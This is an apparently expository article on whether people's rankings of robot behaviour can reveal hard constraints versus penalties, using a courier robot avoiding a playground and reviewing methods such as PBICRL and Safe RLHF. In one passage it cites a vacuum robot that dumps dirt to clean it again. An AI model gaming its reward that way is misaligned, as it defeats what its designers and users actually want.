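# Can people's rankings reveal their constraints? Fixed rewards, learned preferences and noisy feedback

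## Rewards, constraints and rankings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems using people's judgments of behaviour instead of a goal that a programmer writes out in advance. A person compares two things the system has done and picks the better one. A computer fits a numerical score to many such picks, and further training adjusts the system to behave in ways that score well. Early experiments applied the method to video games and simulated robots, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous, as Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

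Much of what people want from a machine is that it stay within certain limits. A care robot, for example, may do its chores in any order as long as it injures nobody. Constraint inference means learning such limits from people's behaviour or their answers to questions. Some researchers now try to do this using people's rankings of behaviour.

Limits are often hard to write down by hand. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway. The distance it should keep from other cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, and nobody has a simple formula for it. Some limits also differ from one user to the next, so an engineer cannot list them all beforehand (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*).

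### A courier robot and a playground

Suppose a shop owner uses a robot to deliver parcels. She values every minute it saves, but she will not let it drive through the playground between her shop and most of her customers.

A *trajectory* is a complete course of behaviour, here one route from the shop to a customer's door. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a trajectory is, and the robot tries to maximise it. Suppose the courier robot's reward is the number of minutes it saves against the shop's promised delivery time. On a typical delivery, the road route saves 2 minutes and the shortcut across the playground saves 6. A robot with only this reward takes the shortcut every time.

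The missing element is a *constraint*, a limit on behaviour. It is usually written in two parts: a *cost*, which measures how far a trajectory violates the limit, and a *threshold*, which is the highest acceptable cost. For the courier, the cost could be the number of metres driven inside the playground, which is 0 for the road and 40 for the shortcut. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the system looks for behaviour that maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below the threshold. When the constraint is unknown, both the cost and the threshold have to come from data.

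A *hard constraint* may never be broken. In the terms of Liu and colleagues' survey, its threshold is the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, so every route must keep out of the playground. A *soft constraint* has a higher threshold, and because the limit applies to the average, some trajectories may far exceed it. With a threshold of 1 metre per delivery, the courier could drive the full 40 metres across the playground once in every forty trips and still comply, which the owner probably did not intend.

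Another way to soften a constraint is to subtract a finite amount, called a *penalty*, from the reward when the robot breaks it. With a penalty of 5 for the playground, the shortcut is worth 6 − 5 = 1 and the road is worth 2, so the robot takes the road. But on a day when the shortcut saves 9 minutes, it is worth 9 − 5 = 4, and the robot takes the shortcut.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) emphasize this difference in *Position*. A constraint rules out any solution that breaks the limit, however well it does otherwise. A fixed penalty turns the same requirement into a trade-off. Its size determines how much a violation counts against other goals, but doesn't specify a level that the system must meet. Lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement, though the change can look like routine tuning.

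Sometimes no rate of exchange gives the right behaviour. If a more relaxed owner tolerates up to 10 metres of playground, and a third route cuts a corner, crossing 10 metres of it and saving 2.5 minutes, then that is the best route she allows. If a penalty per metre replaces her limit, the robot drives straight across when the penalty is below 0.1 minutes per metre and stays on the road when it is above 0.1, so it never cuts the corner. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for a small problem in trigonometric functions, and they trace it to the shape of the trade-off between the goal and the limit. In better-behaved (convex) problems a suitable penalty exists, but someone has to know its value to use it. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for things that people are willing to trade.

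A large enough penalty can also look the same as a ban. If no shortcut in town saves more than 15 minutes over the road, a penalty of 20 keeps the courier out of the playground as reliably as a hard constraint.

### Why ask for rankings?

The owner could try to write the whole reward herself, including the playground, but people are bad at this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. For many tasks, it is unclear how to even start writing the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings.

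She could instead show the robot what to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists two problems with demonstrations. The demonstrator must be able to perform the task well, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. A driver who cuts corners, for example, may want a cautious robot. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and Lambert treats this as one of the main reasons learning from human feedback works so well.

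*Ranking feedback* is a person's ordering of two or more behaviours from better to worse. Usually there are only two, as when the owner says which of two routes they prefer. The owner could instead score each route out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning their preferences.

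The drawback of this convenience is that a ranking is relative. Lambert notes that the answer a person picks need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If the courier's owner compares two routes that both cross the playground, she will probably choose the one that keeps to the edge, but her choice won't reveal that she would forbid both. *Safety labels*, which record whether each behaviour is acceptable on its own, would reveal this. Li and colleagues treat such a label as a special kind of comparison, between the route in question and an imaginary route whose cost is exactly at the threshold, a fixed point that ordinary comparisons lack.

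### From a reward to an answer

To get from rankings back to a reward, a computer needs a *response model*, an assumed rule that links what a person wants to the answers the person gives. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two trajectories A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B),

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

The chance that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is one half when they are equal and rises smoothly towards 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

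The parameter β controls how strongly the person's answers depend on the rewards. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As β grows, smaller differences in reward are enough to make the answer nearly certain, and in the limit the person always picks the option with the higher reward.

With a penalty of 5, the courier's road is worth 2 and the shortcut through the playground is worth 1. If β = 1, the probability that the owner prefers the road is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If β = 5, it is above 0.99. At β = 1, the owner therefore picks the playground in about 27 comparisons out of 100, which is odd for someone who refuses to let the robot drive there. In the model, those answers are noise around a narrow preference for the road.

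Inference reverses this calculation by searching for the rewards that make people's answers most probable. If the owner chose the road 73 times in 100 and β is 1, the road's total reward must be about 1 higher than the shortcut's. Since the shortcut saves 4 more minutes, the playground must carry a penalty of about 5.

That last step assumed that minutes saved are the only other thing she cares about. This is the *known-reward assumption*, that everything about the reward is known except the constraint to be inferred. Papadimitriou and Brown build it into their method by writing the total reward as a known part plus an unknown penalty. Researchers make this assumption because, as Liu and colleagues explain for the case of demonstrations, many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behaviour. For example, the owner may have no objection to driving through playgrounds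 and only want to keep sand out of the wheels.

The formula also doesn't account for accidents. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, it predicts a wrong answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, which seems too low because people sometimes click the wrong button. A *random slip* is an answer reversed by accident, and it is equally likely however far apart the options are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for something similar by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so people get even the easiest comparison wrong 5% of the time.

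### Two pictures of the person who answers

This doesn't settle what the owner's answers measure. One view is that she had a fixed reward in her head before anyone asked, and each answer is a noisy reading of it, much as a bathroom scale can show slightly different weights for the same person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalize this view in a model where the human's reward depends on "static reward parameters" that only the human observes and the robot has to learn. The Bradley–Terry model also fits this view well, since it treats each option as having an underlying strength that the observed choices reflect imperfectly. If this view is right and the errors average out, the way to deal with the noise is to ask more often.

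On the rival view, the owner forms or learns her preference while she answers. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, summed up two decades of research on decision-making in the view that asking people about their preferences often helps construct them and doesn't merely reveal them. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering a question instead of recalling it from a settled view.

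Suppose the question shows the playground empty at eleven at night, with a customer waiting for medicine. The owner may never have thought about such a case, so she puts an answer together from whatever comes to mind. If the previous question showed a child's bicycle by the slide, different considerations come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe people as sampling from a stock of considerations, so a different sample can yield a different answer. The change can also last. Lambert observes that preferences drift with experience and may shift while somebody labels a long series of examples. After two hundred routes, the owner may have formed a settled view about empty playgrounds.

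On this second picture, averaging her answers still produces a number, but it is less clear how much of that number reflects her own preferences, because some of it may come from the wording and order of the questions. Each picture can be right about different questions, and researchers dispute how often people's answers come from a fixed reward.

In the dispute over fixed rewards, "learned preferences" means preferences that people acquire. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the phrase for the model that a computer fits to people's answers. Lambert, for instance, describes reward models as the place where human preferences are learned. A computer can learn preferences in this sense from a person whose own views never changed. "Fitted reward" or "inferred constraint" is a clearer name for what an algorithm learns.

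### Two questions in one

The question of whether rankings can reveal a constraint has two parts. The first is whether an owner's rankings would reveal a ban if she never made mistakes or got tired, and ranked every pair of routes by the same reward and the same ban.

Something is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Rewards often are not identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call a reward partially identifiable when several candidates fit the data equally well and no further data of the same kind could separate them. For example, adding ten minutes to the reward of every route the courier could take would leave the differences between routes unchanged, and therefore the rankings too.

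That ambiguity is harmless, since the robot drives the same routes either way. For Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity matters if the candidates that fit the data would lead to different outcomes. The difference between the ban and the penalty of 20 doesn't matter in a town where no shortcut saves more than 15 minutes. It does matter in a town with a river, where driving through the playground saves half an hour over the road. There, the robot with the ban goes round by the bridge, while the robot with the penalty drives through the playground.

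The second question is whether real people are consistent enough for this to work. That depends partly on their *response instability*, meaning how often a person answers the same question differently on another occasion, and partly on whether their errors scatter evenly or lean in one direction.

The two questions need separate answers because the problems they raise have different remedies. If a perfectly consistent owner's rankings fit both a ban and a penalty, recruiting more careful people or collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't show which is right. Only a different kind of question could help. Extra answers can average out inconsistency when it is noise around a fixed reward, but they may not when being asked changes what people prefer.

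## What perfectly consistent rankings can show

Suppose the courier's owner never makes a mistake and will answer as many questions as anyone likes. Her answers still don't show how much a crossing matters to her, or at what point a worse route becomes unacceptable.

### The size of the penalty

Suppose a road saves r minutes against the promised delivery time and a shortcut across the playground saves s minutes. If the owner attaches a penalty of p minutes to crossing the playground, the shortcut is worth s − p, and she ranks the road first whenever p is greater than s − r. Each such ranking therefore puts a lower bound on the penalty, equal to the extra time the shortcut saves.

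Say she ranks the playground-free route first in thousands of questions, and that the largest saving any shortcut offered over the road was 8 minutes. Her answers show only that the penalty exceeds 8 minutes. Penalties of 9, 25 and 1,000 all fit, and so does a hard constraint, which acts like a penalty larger than any saving. Her rankings therefore don't determine what the robot should do when it later meets a shortcut that saves 20 minutes. It would cross the playground if the penalty were 9 but stay on the road if it were 25.

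More questions of the same kind don't help. Once she has refused to cross the playground to save 8 minutes, refusing to cross it to save 3 adds no information. Comparing two routes that both cross the playground doesn't help either, because the same penalty is subtracted from both and cancels out.

If she once lets the robot cross to save 20 minutes, she has no ban, and the penalty lies between 8 and 20. But no number of refusals can prove a ban, since a bigger saving might have changed her mind.

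The gap matters sooner when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a gravel lane saves 4 minutes, but one time in ten roadworks divert the robot through the playground. The lane is worth 4 − p/10 on average and the road is worth 2, so the lane is better if the penalty p is under 20 minutes. Her answers show only that p is over 8, so they don't settle which route is better. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best behaviour in the environment they came from, even if they leave other questions open. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles on them.

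### The threshold

Now suppose she ranks routes only by how many metres of playground they cross. The road crosses 0, the route that cuts the corner crosses 10, and the straight shortcut crosses 40. If her threshold is 15 metres, the first two routes are acceptable. If each route crossed 10 metres more, making the figures 10, 20 and 50, only the road would be acceptable. Her ranking would be the same in both cases, and also if she accepted all three routes or none of them. It shows that the shortcut is worse than cutting the corner, but not which routes she accepts.

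*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) states that pairwise comparisons identify an order, but not a zero point, a scale or distances. The Bradley–Terry model recovers the distances by making an assumption about errors, but the zero point is still missing. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the only ambiguity left in the standard setting is a constant added to the whole reward. A robot can ignore that constant when looking for the best route, but not when it has to stay below a threshold.

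Soft constraints pose a further problem because they limit the average cost. Suppose the robot takes the straight shortcut on one trip in ten and the road otherwise. If the shortcut's cost is 40, the average is 4, which is within a threshold of 5. If the shortcut's cost is 400, the average is 40, far over the threshold, yet the routes are ranked the same in both cases. Li and colleagues raise this objection to learning constraints from rankings, and they think very large costs are common in practice. For instance, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble.

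### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a reward unlimited comparisons would determine. This depends on whether the person makes errors and whether they compare complete trajectories or fragments. A fragment is a piece of a trajectory, and may contain a single step or no steps.

| What the person compares | What unlimited answers determine |
|---|---|
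| Fragments, with Bradley–Terry errors | The reward of every possible step |
| Complete trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors | Each trajectory's total reward, up to one constant added to all |
| Fragments, without errors | The order of the step rewards and which of them are zero; their relative sizes only in some environments |
| Complete trajectories, without errors | The order of the totals, which at best fixes them up to a constant and a change of scale |
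| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without errors | Each trajectory's total reward, up to a constant and a change of scale |

The top row is so strong because an empty fragment has a reward of exactly zero. If a person prefers a single step to an empty fragment with probability P, the reward of that step is

R = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula solved for the reward.

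People probably don't judge fragments this way. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses one point per step. One clip shows a single step to the left, and another shows two steps towards the treasure. The first clip loses fewer points, but most viewers would choose the second unless they believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. Their choices depend on what they expect to happen next. The courier's owner might likewise dislike a clip in which the robot only turns towards the playground gate. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting a second quantity, the value the person expects from the point where the clip ends. They prove that, under two axioms, this recovers the person's goals even when those expectations are wrong.

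Comparisons of complete trajectories avoid this problem, but they don't show how the reward is divided among the steps. The owner's reward could include a 3-minute bonus for reaching the bridge and a 3-minute penalty for leaving it without changing any complete route's total. This ambiguity is harmless because it never changes which behaviour is best.

What error-free rankings reveal depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give two examples. In one, a robot can do a small job or a large one, and the large job is worth exactly as much as doing the small job twice in a row. A person who never errs ranks these equally, and that tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards. In the other, a single step has a positive reward and everything after it has none, so the reward could be 1 or 1,000 without changing any comparison. For the courier, a tie would occur at the saving that just makes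 a crossing worthwhile, but no saving does so for an owner who bans crossings.

Lotteries reveal size even when every saving on offer is small. Suppose a slow road saves nothing. The owner can have the slow road for certain, or a gamble with a 99% chance of the usual road, which saves 2 minutes, and a 1% chance of the shortcut, which saves 6. The gamble is worth

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (6 − p) = 2.04 − 0.01p,

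so she should accept it if the penalty is below 204 minutes. If she refuses, the penalty is above 204, although no route in the question saves more than 6.

An owner with a true ban would also refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of the banned outcome, or a one-in-a-million chance. Each refusal raises the lower bound on the penalty, but none makes it infinite. Her preferences would fall outside von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, which Skalse and colleagues rely on. That theory assumes that a small enough chance of a bad outcome is always worth taking for some gain. Lotteries still don't determine the added constant, so they give the size of a penalty but not a threshold.

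### Why errors carry information about size

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because how often they err shows how close the decision was. Suppose one owner's penalty for the shortcut is 5 minutes and another's is 7. The road saves 2 minutes, and the shortcut saves 6 before the penalty. If neither owner errs, both choose the road every time, and we can't tell them apart. If both make Bradley–Terry errors with β = 1, the first chooses the road in 73% of comparisons and the second in 95%.

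This only works if the errors have the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely very heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on unlimited data. Suppose the owner chooses the road 73% of the time. If β is 1, the road is ahead by 1 minute and the penalty is 5. If β is 0.5, the road is ahead by 2 minutes and the penalty is 6. An engineer could find β by asking her to compare two playground-free roads whose times are known, but the engineer would have to know that time is the only difference between them she cares about.

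The estimated difference also depends on the shape of the error curve. Suppose her errors follow a bell curve that also gives 73% at a difference of 1 minute. If she chooses the road 99.9% of the time, the bell curve implies that it is ahead by 5.0 minutes, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula implies 6.9. If her only errors were random slips, she would choose the road equally often at every difference, so we couldn't use the percentage to infer how large the difference was.

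Estimates are least reliable when people are nearly unanimous. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three options, where people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these two figures determine how often people prefer A to B. If a fitted model puts the first figure about one percentage point too high, at 99.99%, it predicts that people prefer A to B 99.5% of the time. If it puts the figure about one point too low, at 98.01%, it predicts 50%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimates converge on the true reward up to a constant, and recommends comparing options that are fairly close in reward.

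With a hard constraint, no such options exist. A route through the playground is never close to one that avoids it, and the owner never wavers between them. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) explains that, under the usual way of fitting rewards, the estimated strength of a player who has never lost a match goes to infinity. The estimates are finite only if, for every way of splitting the players into two groups, someone in the second group has beaten someone in the first at least once. An owner who bans the playground violates this condition when the first group is the routes that avoid it and the second is the routes through it, because no route in the second group is ever preferred to one in the first.

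Suppose she chooses the road 100 times out of 100, and β is 1. The probability of this record is 51% if the road is ahead by 5 minutes, 99.5% if it is ahead by 10, and practically 100% if it is ahead by 20. The fit keeps improving as the penalty grows, but the improvement is negligible once the road is ahead by more than 10 minutes. If a program reports a penalty of 12, that number comes from its settings, such as when it stops searching or how strongly it favours small values.

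### How a ban and a penalty come apart

Liu and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two paths to a goal. The shortest path earns 10 but goes through a certain spot, and the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. An expert always takes the second. The spot may be forbidden, or going through it may carry a penalty of 1 + η, where η is any positive number. With the penalty, the first path is worth 10 − (1 + η) = 9 − η, which is less than 9, so the penalty explains the expert's choice just as well as a ban does. It would also explain a ranking that puts the second path above the first.

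In a new place where the second path earns only 9 − 2η and everything else is unchanged, a robot that learned the ban still takes the second path. For a robot that learned the penalty, the first path is worth 9 − η and the second 9 − 2η, so it goes through the spot. With η = 0.5, the values are 8.5 and 8. With η = 0.01, making the safe path worse by just 0.02 is enough to make two robots that behaved identically in training choose different paths.

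A larger penalty would still work under larger changes, but the training data give no reason to choose either a larger penalty or a ban. If the owner would accept a crossing to save 20 minutes, a robot that learned a ban wastes her time whenever such a case comes up.

Researchers who choose constraints do so for other reasons. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is more naturally a hard constraint than a penalty. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) similarly argues that, in safety-critical settings, an explicit set of unsafe states is more useful than a softened version of it. Both arguments are about whether it is worse to mistake a constraint for a penalty or a penalty for a constraint, and an engineer has to decide that before looking at the rankings.

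### Why researchers assume that they know the reward

So far we have assumed that the owner cares only about the crossing and the minutes saved. Without that assumption, her rankings no longer give even a lower bound on how much she minds the crossing. If she also dislikes sand in the wheels, her refusal of a shortcut that is 8 minutes faster shows only that the sand and the crossing together matter more to her than the 8 minutes.

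The known-reward assumption, which comes from research on learning from demonstrations, removes this problem. Scobee and Sastry start from a "nominal" reward and look for the constraints that best explain why the expert departs from it. The nominal reward may describe a generic task, such as reaching the goal quickly or using little energy, or it may come from earlier observations. In one test, they learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from the way people walked later. The algorithm in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise learns only the constraints and combines them with a reward supplied in advance.

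*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that algorithms generally assume observable rewards to guarantee identifiability. This makes the problem solvable, but it isn't evidence that people care about only one thing besides the constraint. The assumption is reasonable when an engineer knows the task. But when the reward leaves something out, the algorithm attributes the missing part to the constraint. For example, it infers a ban on playgrounds from a person's dislike of sand.

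Knowing the reward doesn't make the constraint unique either. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that two constraints can't be distinguished from the demonstrations if they differ only in places the expert never visits. Some algorithms therefore forbid everything the expert didn't do. A common remedy, described by Liu and colleagues, is to choose the smallest set of forbidden states and actions that explains the behaviour. This gives a definite answer by preferring simple constraints, without learning anything more about the expert.

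Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse case, where the constraint is known and the reward is not. Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. The agent also gets a bonus for varying its choices, so without a constraint it takes the better action 88% of the time. When a constraint caps that action at 75%, the agent takes it exactly 75% of the time.

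An observer who knows about the cap can't tell whether the better action is worth 2, 5 or 50, because any reward above about 1.1 pushes the agent up to the cap. An observer who doesn't know about the cap will conclude that the reward is 1.1, since an agent without a cap would choose the action 75% of the time at that reward. If the cap rises to 90%, the agent will choose the action 75% of the time if the reward is 1.1, 88% if it is 2, and 90% if it is 50, so the observer can tell these three rewards apart.

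Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this kind of ambiguity can arise whenever a constraint is active, that is, when the behaviour is right at the limit. Such behaviour helps to locate the limit, but we can't tell from it how much further the agent would have liked to go. They also prove that a learned reward carries over to slightly different environments and to every possible threshold only if the learner has recovered it up to a constant.

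Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the reward need not be fully known in advance. It can be recovered if it is a weighted sum of known features that don't overlap, in a precise sense, with the safety cost. For example, a feature for sand fails this test in a town where every playground is sandy and nothing else is.

### What would make the constraint identifiable

The most direct way to solve the size problem is to offer the owner larger savings. The robot only needs to know whether the penalty exceeds the largest saving the robot will ever meet. Suppose that saving is 45 minutes. If the owner refuses it, the difference between a ban and a large penalty no longer matters. If she accepts, the penalty is between 8 and 45 minutes, and since she never errs, six more questions that each halve the range will locate it to within a minute.

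If no single route saves that much time, the engineer can ask the owner to compare groups of deliveries. One group might cross once and then take fast roads on the next nine trips, while the other never crosses but takes slow roads on all ten. This works as long as minutes and penalties add up across deliveries.

Varied tasks help separate the constraint from the rest of the reward. A paved playground has children but no sand, and an empty building site has sand but no children. If the owner avoids the first and not the second, sand isn't the reason. Kim and colleagues use the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. They observe an expert in several tasks with different known rewards and look for one constraint that explains the expert's behaviour in all of them.

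Kim and colleagues also give conditions under which expert behaviour determines the constraint completely, apart from its scale. There must be as many different expert behaviours as there are combinations of state and action. Each behaviour must reach the limit set by the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. On a grid of 36 squares with four possible moves, that means 144 behaviours. They call the condition strong, and regard exact recovery as a "red herring" on realistic problems. The more modest goal of their algorithm is a robot that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe.

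Neither remedy identifies a threshold, because every comparison is still relative. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each source resolves something the other doesn't. Rankings and safety labels can complement each other this way. If the owner labels the 10-metre route acceptable and the 40-metre route unacceptable, her threshold lies between them, and labels for routes in between would narrow the range.

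Another way to get a fixed point is to let people reject everything on offer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) does this for a language model's answers by adding an outside option to the choices. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over the outside option, and an answer with a negative reward counts as unacceptable. For the courier, the outside option might be to cancel the delivery, but how bad that is would depend on what is being delivered. The owner may prefer cancelling to crossing the playground if the package contains socks, but prefer crossing if it contains medicine.

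Drago and colleagues would also let people say that two trajectories are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. Such an answer shows that speed and safety are separate considerations, which a forced choice would hide. But allowing it makes the learning problem harder and leaves more ambiguities than an added constant. It also wouldn't help much with a ban, since an owner who forbids crossings has no trouble choosing between the road and the shortcut.

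Safety labels are closer to what she means if she is judging the crossing itself, not whether the time saved justifies it. If she labels a shortcut unacceptable because saving 8 minutes isn't worth it, she has to label the same crossing again when it saves 20 minutes.

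## How algorithms infer a constraint from rankings

The first algorithms for inferring constraints used records of an expert's routes instead of rankings, and looked for high-reward routes that the expert never took. Scobee and Sastry assume that the chance of an expert taking a permitted route rises exponentially with its reward, so a fast route missing from the records suggests a ban. Their program adds one ban at a time. It discards any ban that one of the expert's own routes would have broken, then picks the one that rules out the routes with the highest total predicted probability. It stops when another ban would barely improve the match between the predicted and recorded routes. If the courier's owner had made the deliveries herself for a month and always driven round the playground, the program would ban the playground first, because the shortcuts she never took run through it.

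A missing route is weak evidence of a constraint, since people also avoid places they have no reason to visit. In Scobee and Sastry's test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the program found the obstacle but also banned three one-foot squares where nothing stood. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method with the same problem. It learns each expert's preferences together with the bans that all experts share, without assuming the reward is known. In a test on a six-by-six grid with 20 simulated routes, half from an expert who likes grass and half from one who likes rocks, the program correctly banned the water but also banned some dry squares that neither expert had visited.

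Rankings can include bad routes as well as good ones, so a person can show the program what goes wrong instead of leaving it to guess from which routes are missing.

### A switch and a weight for each feature

Papadimitriou and Brown call their method PBICRL, for preference-based Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning. An engineer begins by listing the features of a route that might matter. For the courier these could be minutes saved, metres of playground and metres of sand. Each feature has a known weight n, an unknown weight p and a switch c, which is either 0 or 1. If f is the amount of a feature in one step of the route, the reward for that step is the sum over all features of

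(n + c × p) × f.

Turning on a feature's switch adds the unknown weight to the known weight that the engineer assumed. For instance, the playground's known weight is 0 because the engineer assumed that it didn't matter. If the program turns on the playground's switch and finds a weight of −0.2 per metre, a 40-metre crossing reduces the robot's reward by 8 minutes' worth.

The weight attached to the switch is a penalty, not a ban, and Papadimitriou and Brown say they treat constraints as soft.

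The person doesn't have to compare every pair of routes. She sorts them into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the program assumes that she prefers every route in a better group to every route in a worse one. Three groups of 60 routes give 10,800 comparisons this way. The program then uses a modified Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(m − β(r(A) − r(B)))).

Here r is the average reward per step, which lets the program compare routes of different lengths. Averaging also makes one forbidden step count a tenth as much in a route ten times as long. The engineer sets the *margin* m for each pair of groups, and a margin of 0 gives the usual formula. With a margin of 3 and β = 1, A must be ahead by 3 for the probability to reach one half, and by 6 for it to reach 95%. A larger margin therefore makes the program push the two groups' rewards further apart.

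To find the switches and weights, the program runs a random search of a kind known as Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. It starts with random switches and weights.
2. It picks one feature at random and either flips its switch or changes its weight by a small random amount.
3. It calculates how probable the person's grouping would be with the new settings.
4. If the grouping is at least as probable as before, it keeps the change. If the grouping is only half as probable, it keeps the change half the time, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent answer.
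5. After many rounds, it reports the most probable settings it has found.

This is fast because the program only scores routes it already has. Many earlier methods had to recompute the robot's best behaviour for every candidate constraint. On two simulated robots, PBICRL took a little under an hour, while a competing method took about six hours.

### How well PBICRL does

In one test, a point moves across a flat map towards a goal, and the map contains an orange region it should avoid and a red one that is much worse. The true feature weights are 1 for closeness to the goal, −10 for being in the orange region, −100 for being in the red region and −1 for not having arrived yet. Papadimitriou and Brown gave the program the first and last of these weights, and it had to find the penalties for the two regions. They also supplied 60 trajectories in each of three groups and averaged the results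 over five runs.

With every margin at 0, the program turned on the right two switches. An older method without switches also put weight on features that needed no correction. But PBICRL's penalty for the red region was still too small. This is unsurprising, since all 10,800 comparisons went the same way, and unanimous answers give little information about the size of a penalty.

Papadimitriou and Brown assumed that the expert could also say how far apart the groups were, and that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. They ran the inference with different margins and kept the margins whose results reproduced this ratio. The inferred penalties then came much closer to the true ones.

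A ratio of four to one, though, gives information about distances, which rankings leave out. The ratio also agreed with the group averages calculated from the true weights, so the imagined expert had made a very good estimate. A shop owner might be able to say that driving through the playground is worse than arriving late, but would find it much harder to say that it is four times worse.

PBICRL can also estimate the boundary where a constraint begins. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that runs along a track, and in this test it lost 50 points whenever it was past position 8. Ant, a four-legged robot, lost 100 points whenever it was past position 10. PBICRL's average squared error was 0.073 for HalfCheetah and 0.20 for Ant, so its estimates were typically off by about a quarter of a unit and half a unit. The comparison method, which learns from demonstrations, had average squared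 errors of 69.74 and 103.37. Its estimates were off by about 8 and 10 units because it tended to place the boundary near the robot's starting point.

However, the two methods had different data. PBICRL received 100 good runs and 100 bad ones, while the other method received 200 runs described as good, some of which crossed the line, and no group of bad runs. The bad runs were the ones that crossed the line, so the grouping labeled every run as safe or unsafe, and PBICRL only had to find the position that separated the two groups. The large difference in error is better evidence for the value of bad examples than for the value of PBICRL.

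The result also depends on having enough runs. With 20 runs in each group, the HalfCheetah error averaged 50.68 with a standard deviation of 98.68, roughly what one complete failure in five attempts would produce. With 200 runs in each group, the error fell to 0.017.

### Adding safety labels

If good and bad groups work mainly because they act as safety labels, it makes sense to ask people for the labels directly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this for language models. It fits one score for how helpful an answer is and another, called the cost, for how harmful it is. It learns the cost from people's comparisons of two answers and their labels of each answer as safe or unsafe. To fit both into the Bradley–Terry formula, it treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

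*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparisons outweigh the labels. Eight answers to the same question give 28 comparisons but only 8 labels. Even when two answers are both harmless, the comparison raises the cost of the slightly worse one and may push it over the boundary between safe and unsafe. In one example whose correct label is safe, the Safe RLHF model gives a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while a model trained in a different way gives 0.05. The severity of the problem depends on how many answers people compare at a time. Two answers give only one comparison and two labels.

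*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), which uses safety labels instead of rankings. It assumes that the reward and the threshold are known and that each step is either safe or unsafe. The program cuts each trajectory into segments. An evaluator watches them and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Li and colleagues nevertheless group RLSF with the Bradley–Terry methods.

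RLSF has to infer which step made a segment unsafe. It gives every step the label of its segment, then counts a step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If most of the courier's trips along a harmless lane continue through the playground, the lane appears mostly in unsafe segments, so RLSF counts it as unsafe too.

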